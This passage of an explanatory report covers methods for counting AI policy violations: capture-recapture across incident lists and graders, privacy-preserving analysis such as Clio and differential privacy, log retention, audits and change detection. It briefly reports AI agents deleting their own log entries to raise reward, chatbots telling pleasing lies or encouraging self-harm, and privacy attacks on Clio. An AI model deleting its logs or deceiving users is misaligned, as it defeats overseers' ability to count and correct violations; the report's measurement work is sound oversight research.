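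Copying between lists instead lowers the estimate. In the table's third row, list B's editors have time for only 40 cases and take some of them from list A. The estimate drops to 60 × 40/24 = 100, although the number of violations and the lengths of the lists have not changed. AI incident collections do draw on one another. Kumar and colleagues relied on English summaries in the AI Incident Database for some events outside the English-speaking world, so those events were bound to appear in both collections.

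Lists can overlap too much even when nobody copies cases from one to the other. Suppose half of the 200 cases are serious. List A contains 50 serious and 10 mild cases, list B contains 30 and 10, and they share 15 serious cases and one mild one. Calculating separately for serious and mild cases correctly gives 100 of each, but pooling the cases gives 60 × 40/16 = 150 in total. Separating them corrects the error here, though the estimate for mild cases then depends on a single match. With AI violations, the features that make a case easy to find may be ones that nobody recorded.

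False cases usually make the estimate too high, because an error on one list rarely has a match on the other. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that compared hospital records with reports of drug side effects, therefore required every case to be real and both lists to use the same case definition. AI incident counts can fall far short of that standard. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) corrects each category's count for classifier errors, since at a positive predictive value of 30%, 70% of the cases assigned to a category don't belong there.

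### Three or more lists

With only two lists, nobody can test whether they are independent, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes. A third list reveals some dependence. If cases on list C appear on both A and B more often than expected by chance, A and B are probably related.

Statisticians usually describe such relationships with a log-linear model. Let $i$, $j$ and $k$ equal 1 if a case is on lists A, B and C respectively, and 0 otherwise. The model for the expected number of cases with each pattern is

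$$\log \mu_{ijk} = \beta_0 + \beta_A i + \beta_B j + \beta_C k + \beta_{AB}\,ij + \beta_{AC}\,ik + \beta_{BC}\,jk + \beta_{ABC}\,ijk$$

The two-letter terms let pairs of lists depend on each other. The last term, the three-way interaction, lets the relationship between two lists differ according to whether a case is on the third.

The model has eight unknown numbers, but three lists give only seven counts, because nobody observes the cases that are on none of them. Analysts normally solve this by setting $\beta_{ABC}$ to zero. With $x_{ijk}$ for the observed counts, the estimated number of missing cases is then

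$$\hat{x}_{000} = \frac{x_{111}\,x_{100}\,x_{010}\,x_{001}}{x_{110}\,x_{101}\,x_{011}}$$

The data can't show whether $\beta_{ABC}$ is zero, because its value depends on the missing count. Adding more lists doesn't remove the problem, since there is always one more unknown than there are observed counts.

*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows how much the choice of model can matter. The study used three lists of people in England in 2009–10 who took heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine. One list covered people who had been in treatment, one people arrested for drug possession, and one people on probation. Together the lists contained 192,551 people, who were divided into seven counts, one for each combination of lists a person could appear on. Four models fitted these counts perfectly, each with a different assumption about the people on no list.

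| Assumption | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No three-way interaction | 927,000 | 840,700–1,024,800 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 404,000 | 394,500–414,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 373,200 | 354,400–394,200 |
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 288,000 | 285,900–290,100 |

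The third estimate applies Lincoln–Petersen reasoning to people outside treatment. Of these, 4,491 were only on the arrest list, 14,038 only on the probation list and 349 on both, so the estimated number on neither list is 4,491 × 14,038/349, or about 180,600.

The usual rule selects the first row. That estimate is more than three times the figure the government had published and would mean that 2.7% of adults aged 15–64 used heroin or crack, which experts considered infeasible. Adding a fourth list, of prisoners, raised the estimate to 1,614,000.

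Jones and colleagues blame referrals, at least in part. Police and probation officers send people to treatment, so some people are on the treatment list because they were already on another list. They add to the overlap but give no information about who is missing. In two simulated populations of 200,000 with referrals, the usual rule gave totals of about 173,800 and 306,500, and neither 95% interval contained the true total. For the second population, four models fit perfectly, but none of their intervals contained the true total either. A model built around the actual referrals gave 199,800, but an analyst would need to know how people moved between the lists to choose it.

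### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a less ambitious calculation. If many cases appear on only one list and few appear on two, many others probably appear on none. With $k$ lists, $n$ distinct cases, $f_1$ cases on exactly one list and $f_2$ on exactly two, a common version is

$$\hat{N}_{\text{min}} = n + \frac{k-1}{k} \times \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The result is a lower bound because it allows for some cases being harder to find than others, and few of the hardest cases may appear on any list. But this version also assumes that the lists are equally thorough, and when they aren't, the result can exceed the true number. The lists of 60 and 40 have $f_1 = 76$ and $f_2 = 12$, which gives a "minimum" of 208 when the true number is 200.

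Repeated runs of one AI grader are closer to equally thorough, but false cases can greatly inflate the estimate. Snyk (2026), a software security company, had AI models review the same code five times. Of the 161 findings that the company's own scanner hadn't listed, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Suppose 25 had appeared in exactly two runs. The formula would give a minimum of about 263 flaws. If half of the 80 single-run findings were false alarms, removing them would lower that minimum to about 147.

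Chao's formula sets no upper limit, so it can't show whether the hidden cases are few or many. Neither the formula nor a log-linear model can count violations that had no chance of reaching any list, such as those in traffic that nobody logs.

### Should analysts use the method at all?

Epidemiologists have argued about this for decades. Hook and Regal reviewed the method and its limitations in 1995. According to Jones and colleagues, Hook and Regal urged caution when a statistical criterion selects the model that includes every pairwise interaction. That is how the English data produced the estimate of 927,000. Jones and colleagues go further and advise against choosing a model by fit alone. They recommend picking lists that relate to each other in simple ways, recording the date and source of each entry, and asking experts how cases pass between lists.

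In *Capture-recapture methods*, Tilling (2001) argues that disease registers should estimate how many cases they miss, rather than assume, as they often do, that careful work has found everyone. For example, an international project on heart attacks and strokes treated its centres as equally complete if they met certain criteria, such as finding enough people who had died outside hospital. Tilling objects that nobody had shown those criteria to be necessary or sufficient. The same objection applies to a developer that treats its flagged violations as a complete count because its classifier scanned all traffic.

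Researchers also disagree about which formula to use. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015), in *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, defended the Lincoln–Petersen and Chao estimates against a paper that favoured a different approach. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* compared five estimators in simulations and found that each was biased in at least one scenario. Researchers still use the method partly because the alternatives can be worse. For example, surveys seriously undercount people who use illegal drugs, as *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* explains.

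A reasonable compromise is to publish a range based on how strongly the lists might depend on each other. An odds ratio of 1 means that two lists are independent, and a higher one means that cases on one list are more likely to be on the other. The estimated number of missing cases is multiplied by this ratio:

$$\hat{N} = n + \theta \times \frac{48 \times 28}{12}$$

In the original example, $n$ is 88. An odds ratio $\theta$ of 0.5 gives a total of 144, and a ratio of 2 gives 312. An analyst who can't defend a narrower range for the ratio shouldn't report 200 as though chance were the only source of error.

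### Undetected software defects

Several inspectors often read the same software design or code and list the defects they find. Researchers have applied capture-recapture to these lists since at least 1992. The more the lists overlap, the fewer undiscovered defects should remain. According to Theodoro's summary of this research, the main weakness is dependence between the inspectors. They all find the obvious defects and miss the subtle ones, so the method underestimates how many remain.

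*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers other estimators for when inspectors report only how many defects each found. It describes capture-recapture as more precise when the number of defects they found in common is also known.

The same questions arise with AI reviewers. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found every SQL injection flaw (a way to slip commands into a database) on the scanner's list, but only 8% of the missing limits on resource use. The scanner scored 100% on every type of flaw because the list was made up of its own findings. Pooling the types would hide that Claude and the scanner agree almost completely on some and hardly at all on others.

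Theodoro cites two other recent AI applications. One estimates how complete an AI security audit is by treating each way of examining the software as a separate list. In the other, several AI judges looked for wrong labels in a dataset. The intervals were valid, but so wide that they were no more useful than a count of the errors found.

### Two news databases and self-harm

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor seem like natural lists to compare. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both for cases in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. After excluding general stories and safety tests, they found two individual cases from 2024 and six from 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and one from 2024 and three from 2025 in the OECD monitor.

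Without a case-by-case match, the overlap for 2025 could be anything from zero to three.

| Cases in both databases, 2025 | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite estimate | 27 |
| 1 | 18 | 13 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

For 2024, Chapman's estimate is two if the databases share a case and five if they don't.

Even a perfect match would not make these estimates trustworthy. Mengesha and colleagues say the databases probably share many of their news sources, and a death that several newspapers cover is likely to enter both, which pushes the estimate down. The case definitions also differ slightly, since the six cases include suicidal thoughts and the three include a murder-suicide. Before the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD results, the searches had produced 12 and 77 matching entries for 2025. With an overlap of three, those numbers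 would have given a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 308.

At best, the calculation estimates how many cases might have reached the news, and most cases never do. Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's figures with data on ChatGPT's user numbers and chatbots' shares of web traffic. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. This is probably too high, because it applies failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test to ordinary conversations. It also counts conversations, whereas the databases mostly record people who came to harm. But even a thousandth of it would be 4,000 conversations, so we can infer almost nothing about how often chatbots fail in this way from an estimate of six or 27 cases.

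### User reports and classifier flags

A developer can match user reports to classifier flags exactly, since both refer to a logged conversation, but it has to remove the false flags before estimating the total. Suppose again that a service has 1,000 violations, and a classifier flags 10,890 conversations, including 900 of the violations. Users report 100 violations, of which the classifier flagged 90. If the developer uses only the confirmed flags, it estimates 900 × 100/90 = 1,000 violations, which is correct. If it uses all the flags, it estimates 12,100.

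Independence is harder to arrange. Users complain about deleted files and invented facts, while classifiers often look for forbidden content that the user wanted and won't report, so the lists will share too few cases and the estimate will be too high. The estimate will be too low if the developer trains the classifier on user reports, or if a flag triggers a notice that prompts the user to complain. Both act like referrals between the police and drug treatment. A developer should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of violation and record whether the flag or the report came first.

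A convincing lie that pleases the user is unlikely to appear on either list, so the overlap between the lists on other cases cannot show how common such lies are.

### Two graders on the same logs

Two graders are more likely to miss different violations if they work differently, for example if one is an AI model and the other checks an agent's claims against its tool records. Two runs of the same model are a poor choice because they miss most of the same violations. If the runs agreed completely, as Anthropic's repeated transcript scans did, the estimated number of missed cases would be zero, however many both had overlooked.

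The best second list is a random sample of all traffic that people have graded carefully. Suppose the AI grader has found 60 confirmed violations, and people then grade a random fifth of all conversations and find 40, including 12 of those 60. Capture-recapture estimates 200 violations in total (60 × 40 / 12). This estimate doesn't depend on what the AI grader tends to miss, because every violation had the same chance of entering the sample. But the developer no longer needs capture-recapture, because 40 violations in a fifth of the traffic already imply about 200. The overlap adds an estimate of the AI grader's sensitivity, 12 out of 40, or 30%.

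Capture-recapture is therefore most useful when violations are too rare to appear in such a sample or when the logs to sample from are incomplete.

### Counting actions that no log recorded

Theodoro tested the method on incomplete logs in an experiment where the true number of actions was known. Two programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents that had worked through support tickets. One log recorded the requests as the programs sent them, and another recorded them as the receiving software got them. A third record showed the final state of the data and any outgoing messages, so it missed actions that a later action had undone. In the main test, the software that carried both logs crashed and stayed down for 15 to 45 seconds in each run. On average, 6.8% of actions reached none of the three records.

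The estimator combined the two logs into one list and used the final state as the other. In an invented run with roughly the same proportions, the logs contain 275 actions, the final state shows 199, and 166 appear in both. The estimate is 275 × 199/166, or about 330 actions, compared with 308 distinct actions in the records.

The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. The median error was about four actions, versus 22 for simply counting distinct actions. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, many of which occurred when the laptop running the test was asleep or low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the interval contained the true count in 269 of 300 runs, which is too uncertain to show that the method met its 90% target.

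The method needed the final state as well as the two logs. With the logs alone, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Both logs had lost records in the same crashes, so comparing them could not reveal those losses.

Theodoro also simulated losses in complete logs, and the method often failed without any warning in its output:

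- When records went missing a fifth more often for actions that the final state couldn't show, the share of intervals containing the true count fell to 19%. The intervals were barely wider than before.
- When agents ran many actions through a script that the logs recorded as a single call, the share was 76%.
- When the analyst matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact ID, it was 89% in one simulated workplace and 40% in another.

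A narrow interval doesn't rule out these problems, so a developer has to check for them by examining how its logging works. If a trustworthy counter already numbers every action, the developer should use that instead of overlapping lists.

The experiment also counted all actions, not just violations. If an agent's logs miss 22 actions, a developer could assume that those broke the rules as often as the recorded ones did. That may be reasonable if a crash caused the gap, but if the agent deleted the evidence of its violations, the missing actions will include a far higher share of violations than the recorded ones. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes without being asked, when doing so raised their reward.

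## How can violations be counted while protecting users' privacy?

A developer can grade conversations inside a restricted system and publish only totals, after adding enough random noise to hide whether any one person's conversations were counted. The noise barely changes a count in the hundreds, but it can be larger than a count of five. This method also doesn't cover conversations that the developer has agreed not to keep or read, which may have a different violation rate.

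### What information does counting require?

A grader needs the text of a conversation to judge it against a case definition, and that text may describe an illness, a debt or an affair. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that people's conversations with AI may be among the most sensitive records they will ever have.

The developer needs a code for each user to tell whether ten violations involved one person or ten. But the code links a user's conversations, and each conversation adds clues about who the user is. To compare rates between groups, the developer also needs details such as language, country or age, which can identify a person in a small group.

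Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 people, one resident in 50 is a nurse, one in 50 has twins and one in 100 has recently divorced. If these facts are unrelated, about 2,000 residents are nurses, 40 of those have twins, and on average 0.4 of those have recently divorced. A user who mentions all three is probably the only person in the city who fits.

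Automated removal of personal details is also unreliable. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) asked AI models to summarise 100 invented medical chats without identifying information. Claude Haiku 3's summaries still revealed the patient's gender in 53% of chats, the disease in 49% and the age in 22%.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out a stricter test from draft guidelines by the EU's data protection regulators. Data are anonymous only if nobody can use them to single out one person, match that person to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about that person.

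### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic's Clio, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights, lets analysts study conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
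3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.

Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

To test the privacy protections, the researchers had an AI model rate text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), treating 1 and 2 as unacceptable. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text was unacceptable, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries. None of the final group summaries scored below 4. The model had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, although the researchers had made the unsafe examples by inserting invented private details into safe ones.

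In 2026, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results of three studies. The team couldn't identify anyone, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

The Imperial team worked only from published results, but Annamalai and colleagues considered an attacker who could also add conversations to the data. They tested a local copy of Clio on the invented medical chats, mixed with public chats. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named a disease for 17 of the 100 patients and was right every time. With models from the Qwen family, the attacker named a disease for 65 and was nearly always right.

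These tests left out Clio's final privacy check. When the researchers ran it separately, it flagged none of 163 group summaries that had revealed a disease. The attack became harder as the data grew. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it succeeded for 2% of patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because outsiders don't know a study's questions or dates in advance and their conversations would have to be randomly sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. Kairouz works at Google and helped develop a rival to Clio, but the results show that Clio's automated check can miss serious leaks. Nobody has published a test of the attack on Anthropic's live system.

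### Minimum group sizes can hide rare violations

Suppose a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, and Clio drops groups of fewer than 50. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 12 cases, so the failure would not appear as a group of its own. The developer would need a million conversations to expect 50 cases, or 20 million to expect 50 in each of 20 equally common languages. Even that many cases might not form a group. If Clio groups conversations by task, 12 agents that lied about 12 different tasks could end up in 12 groups.

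A developer that searches for a named violation can hide the exact count and still inform readers by reporting "fewer than 50". In this sample, that would put the rate below 20 per 100,000. If the developer leaves the violation out of the table, readers may assume there were no cases.

Hiding small counts doesn't always protect users' privacy. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation shows high frustration.

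Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This division is sensible because investigators need to find individual cases, while the public needs only the totals.

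Even for common violations, the size of a Clio group is a poor measure of prevalence. Anthropic warns that group descriptions tend to exaggerate safety problems, that two runs on the same data produce different groups, and that each conversation goes into only one group even though about 10% cover several topics. Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if the prompt tells it to name one. The accuracy figures from 2024 cover only topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, as a grader with a case definition does.

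### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, whatever else an attacker knows. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data. A procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) sets the strength of the protection. When it is 1, including a person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, and when it is 0.1, at most 1.1 times as likely. Many systems also add a small constant, delta, to the right-hand side, which weakens the guarantee slightly.

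The Laplace mechanism achieves this for a count by adding random noise $x$ with the probability density

$$p(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta}\,e^{-\varepsilon|x|/\Delta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the most that one user can change the count. Suppose $\Delta$ is 1 and the true count is 5 with a certain user and 4 without. A published figure of 6 then requires noise of 1 if the user is in the data and 2 if not. Noise of 2 is less likely than noise of 1 by a factor of exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$, and no other published figure gives a larger ratio. Someone who sees the 6 therefore can't be confident that the user is in the data.

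The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta/\varepsilon$, or about 1.4 when $\Delta$ and epsilon are both 1.

| Epsilon | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of 5 cases | As a share of 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 28% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 283% | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | 141 | 2,828% | 28% |

With epsilon at 1, the noise changes a count by at most about 3 in 95% of cases. A true count of 5 could appear as 2 or 8, while a true count of 500 would usually appear as between 497 and 503.

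If the cases come from a random sample, a count of 5 already has a sampling error of about 2.2. Adding the noise raises the error to about 2.6, so this level of privacy adds little error. At an epsilon of 0.1, the combined error would be about 14, making the count almost useless.

The guarantee also depends on how many cases one user can contribute. If one person could add 20 cases, the noise would have to be 20 times as large, with a standard deviation of 28. The developer can avoid this by counting users with at least one violation instead of counting violations.

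Repeated releases weaken the protection. If a developer published the same count 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the results and reduce the error from 1.4 to 0.14. A person's total privacy loss is usually calculated by adding up the epsilons of all releases that include them. Weekly counts with an epsilon of 1 would therefore add up to 52 over a year for someone who used the service every week. To keep the yearly total at 1, the developer would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 74 every week, which is about 15% of a count of 500. A single yearly count would need noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4.

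### Urania and newer methods

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Clio with differential privacy that Google researchers built. The software groups conversations using a noisy method and adds noise to the group sizes. An AI model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation.

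The summaries lost much of their detail as privacy increased. Without noise, they covered 91% of the topics that a simplified copy of Clio had found. With the weakest privacy setting they covered 72%, and with the strongest only 8%. The epsilons for each step add up to about 17 for the weakest setting and 5 for the strongest. With a total of 5, one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely, so even the strongest setting tested gives a fairly weak guarantee.

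AI judges preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62–70% of comparisons, but both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when scored separately. Urania protects individual conversations rather than everything a user has written. Google has since used Urania to study image generation and editing, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

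*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents another Google method, which sorts conversations into categories and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. With an epsilon of 1, an AI agent that saw only the released data correctly answered 63% of factual questions about a public chat collection, compared with 6% using Urania. The researchers designed SHIP for such questions, so the comparison favours it. Rare categories can fall below SHIP's privacy threshold, so a model uses general knowledge to suggest which ones are likely missing.

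Urania and SHIP are useful for learning what people do with AI. A developer that already has a case definition doesn't need to discover the category, so it can count the cases and add Laplace noise to the total.

Differential privacy protects the published results but doesn't stop the developer from reading the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system Google has deployed that also restricts the developer's access. Users' devices encrypt the data and specify which processing steps they allow. An AI model summarises the data inside secure hardware that Google can't inspect, and only differentially private results leave it. Outsiders can verify that the software follows these rules.

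### Conversations that the developer can't count

Privacy choices remove conversations from the sampling frame, and the rest may not be typical. For example, Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, business traffic and coding agents from their ChatGPT study. People may choose Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects. Business customers write their own instructions for the model, and a coding agent has more chances to break a rule during a long run than a chatbot has in one reply.

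Deleted chats cause a similar bias if people delete the ones that went badly, so the developer should sample conversations soon after they take place. When people run a model on their own machines, its developer usually sees neither the violations nor the number of conversations.

Opt-outs can also create a false trend. Suppose a service has 100 violations in a million conversations. Some users then opt out, which removes 5% of the conversations and 40% of the violations from the data. The measured rate falls from 10 to 6.3 per 100,000, although the system hasn't changed.

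A developer can calculate bounds on the overall violation rate to show how much the unmeasured conversations might matter. Suppose it can measure 70% of conversations and finds 10 violations per 100,000 of them.

| Assumption about the excluded 30% | Overall rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing known | 7 to 30,007 |
| Between half and four times the measured rate | 8.5 to 19 |
| No violations in 10,000 random conversations from the excluded group | 7 to 16 |

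The first row allows for anything from no violations in the excluded conversations to a violation in every one. The second is only as reliable as the developer's reasons for choosing that range. The third uses the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 30 per 100,000 for the excluded group. This method requires customers' permission to grade those conversations, and the sample isn't random if only the customers least concerned about privacy agree.

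### Health records and chat logs have different legal protection

US doctors and laboratories can make the disease reports that state law requires without a patient's consent, because HIPAA, the main federal law on health records, permits it. Patients therefore can't opt out of being counted, but the law restricts how officials may use and share the records.

AI developers mostly rely on their own terms of service and on users' choices about data use. In the EU, they also need a lawful basis under data protection law, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the user's rights don't override. These arrangements give users more control than patients have over disease reports, but they make the count of violations less complete.

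Apparent child sexual abuse material is the closest counterpart to a notifiable disease, because US law requires OpenAI to report it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even when a customer's contract otherwise forbids retention.

### Should developers keep logs for safety?

Anthropic and OpenAI handle business customers' data differently. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days when these customers use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. OpenAI lets eligible API customers have their prompts and responses deleted after it processes the request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

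The main argument for keeping logs is that some misuse is visible only across several requests. Someone planning a cyberattack could ask a series of questions that each look like ordinary research. Logs also let a developer investigate reported failures, check its grader against human judgement and regrade old conversations when a definition changes.

The argument against storing conversations is that they can leak, and courts can order a company to hand them over. Customers also send trade secrets and other people's personal data. According to CDO Magazine, OpenAI argues that compulsory retention can conflict with customers' security obligations or their promises to the people they serve.

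Measuring a violation rate requires storing far fewer conversations than catching attackers does. A service with 100 million conversations a week could keep a random 1%, delete the rest and still estimate a rate of 10 per 100,000 to within about 10%. But that sample would probably contain none of any one attacker's requests, or too few to reveal the plan. Measuring rates therefore justifies keeping a small sample, and only detecting individual threats could justify keeping every conversation.

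OpenAI has proposed a compromise called Private Safety Processing, which it planned to start rolling out in September 2026. The customer stores the data or holds the encryption keys. Software looks for misuse across requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal, but no text. OpenAI could count these signals, but it couldn't tell how many were false alarms without reading some of the conversations, so customers would have to check a random sample and report the results. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

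Users would also have to trust that the signals contain no more than OpenAI describes. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) proposes recording each disclosure's exact contents, recipient and reason in a log the user can inspect. The system slowed an AI agent's tasks by only about 0.4%. If the secure hardware works as intended, the provider can't hide an improper disclosure from a user who checks the log, though the system doesn't prevent such disclosures.

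### How outsiders can check the counts

In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR design their own studies of Claude. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only Clio's summaries and counts. Anthropic could review the work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information, and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it couldn't otherwise block unwelcome findings. It altered or removed fewer than 5% of Clio's conversation groups in each study and told the researchers why.

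The researchers couldn't compare Claude's answers with the original text, so they tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled Claude. The company also found the pilot slow and expensive.

This kind of access is good for studying how people use AI, but to audit a violation rate, an auditor needs to read the text and find out how often the grader is wrong. One solution is a secure room or computer system in which auditors choose a random sample, read it without copying anything, and take away only their totals. At three minutes each, 1,000 conversations would take one person 50 hours. If the auditor found no violations in 1,000 conversations that the grader had passed as clean, the rule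 of three would put the rate of missed violations below 0.3%. A sample of this size could expose a very poor grader, but it couldn't confirm a claimed rate of 10 per 100,000.

Auditors can read far more text if users donate their conversations, as they did for WildChat. But donors may differ from other users, and forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to representative conversations than auditors do, and suggests that better public datasets could narrow the gap. An auditor could develop and test a grader on donated chats, then use the limited time in the secure room to check whether its error rates are the same on private ones.

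## When should a measured rate change a policy?

A developer should change a policy when a measured rate has moved by more than it normally does from week to week and the new policy would prevent more harm than it causes. To credit a policy with an improvement, the developer also has to rule out other explanations, such as a new grader or a different mix of users. Published attempts to link AI policies to falling harm are weak, mostly because they rely on news reports or on tests designed to be difficult.

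### Is the change bigger than the noise?

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest change that a measurement will usually pick up. By convention, "usually" means 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If a weekly sample contains about $k$ violations, the smallest detectable difference between two weeks, as a share of the rate, is roughly

$$\text{MDE} \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sqrt{2k}}{k} \approx \frac{4}{\sqrt{k}}$$

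With 1,000 violations in each sample, a developer can reliably detect a change of about 13%. With 100, the change has to be about 40%, and with ten, the count has to more than double.

Pinterest's system compares seven-day averages and alerts a member of staff when a weekly shift exceeds the minimum detectable effect, which Dobi and colleagues report as 5–6.5% in three policy areas. This threshold is cautious. Chance alone would trigger an alert in about 0.5% of comparisons, but a real change exactly as large as the minimum detectable effect would trigger one only half the time.

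The calculation assumes that each day's error is independent, but Dobi and colleagues warn that real errors often persist from one day to the next. If the correlation between errors one day apart were 0.5, and halved with each further day, the smallest detectable change would be about 50% larger.

A control chart compares each week's count with limits usually set three standard deviations above and below the average of an earlier, stable period. Suppose a developer grades 200,000 conversations a week and normally finds 20 violations. The standard deviation is about 4.5, so the upper limit is 33. The chart will catch a sudden jump to 40, but it could take months to catch a lasting rise to 26.

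A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, catches smaller rises by adding up the excess from successive weeks:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - c)$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's count, and $c$ is a value between the normal level and the level the developer wants to catch, so $c$ could be 23 for a rise from 20 to 26. The developer might set the alarm at 15, where chance alone would trigger it roughly once in five years.

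| Week | Violations | Violations minus 23 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 26 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 28 | +5 | 8 |
| 7 | 25 | +2 | 10 |
| 8 | 29 | +6 | 16 (alarm) |

No single week reached the control chart's limit, but the CUSUM alarm went off in the fourth week of the rise. A developer that ran the same CUSUM on 20 kinds of violation should expect a false alarm about every three months.

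These limits account only for sampling error, but the true rate also changes, as ChatGPT's week-to-week variation shows. In the categories that varied most, however, Williams and colleagues found larger changes between models than during one model's deployment. So the larger the change after a release, the better the evidence that the new model behaves differently.

The developer should set its limits using the variation it has seen in past weeks. Limits based on sampling error alone produce more false alarms as the number of violations grows. Suppose the true rate typically varies by 20% from week to week. With 20 violations a week, allowing for this raises the upper limit only from 33 to 38. With 2,000 violations a week, limits based on sampling error alone would be about 7% either side of the average, and the count would cross them through ordinary variation in roughly three weeks out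 of four.

### What caused the change?

Comparing the average before a policy with the average after it can mislead if the rate was already changing. An interrupted time series allows for the earlier trend:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 D_t (t-T) + e_t$$

The policy starts in week $T$, and $D_t$ is 0 before then and 1 afterwards. $\beta_1$ is the existing trend, $\beta_2$ is the immediate jump, $\beta_3$ is the change in the trend and $e_t$ is random error.

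Suppose a violation rate falls by one per 100,000 conversations every week, from 40 in week 1 to 25 in week 16, and the developer introduces a filter in week 9. The average rate is 22% lower after the filter (28.5) than before it (36.5). But this is no evidence that the filter helped, because the rate fell at the same pace before and after, with no extra drop in week 9.

This method can't separate the effects of two changes that happen in the same week. A major release may bring a new model, revised rules, a new grader and many curious users. The developer can account for the new rules and grader by regrading stored conversations from before the release, but it needs a comparison group to account for the change in users.

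A staggered release can provide a comparison group. The developer randomly chooses half of its accounts to get the new filter now and gives it to the rest a few weeks later. Suppose both groups start at 30 violations per 100,000 conversations, and then a new school term brings riskier requests. The rate is now 27 with the filter and 36 without it. A before-and-after comparison would put the filter's effect at a 10% reduction, but comparing the two groups puts it at 25%.

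Randomising accounts is better than randomising messages, because someone who is refused may try again. Users can still tell people in the other group how to get past the filter. If the developer instead releases the filter country by country, the groups may differ from the start. The developer can compare how much the rate changed in each country, but must then assume that the rates would have followed the same trend without the filter.

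### Did any policy reduce deepfake incidents?

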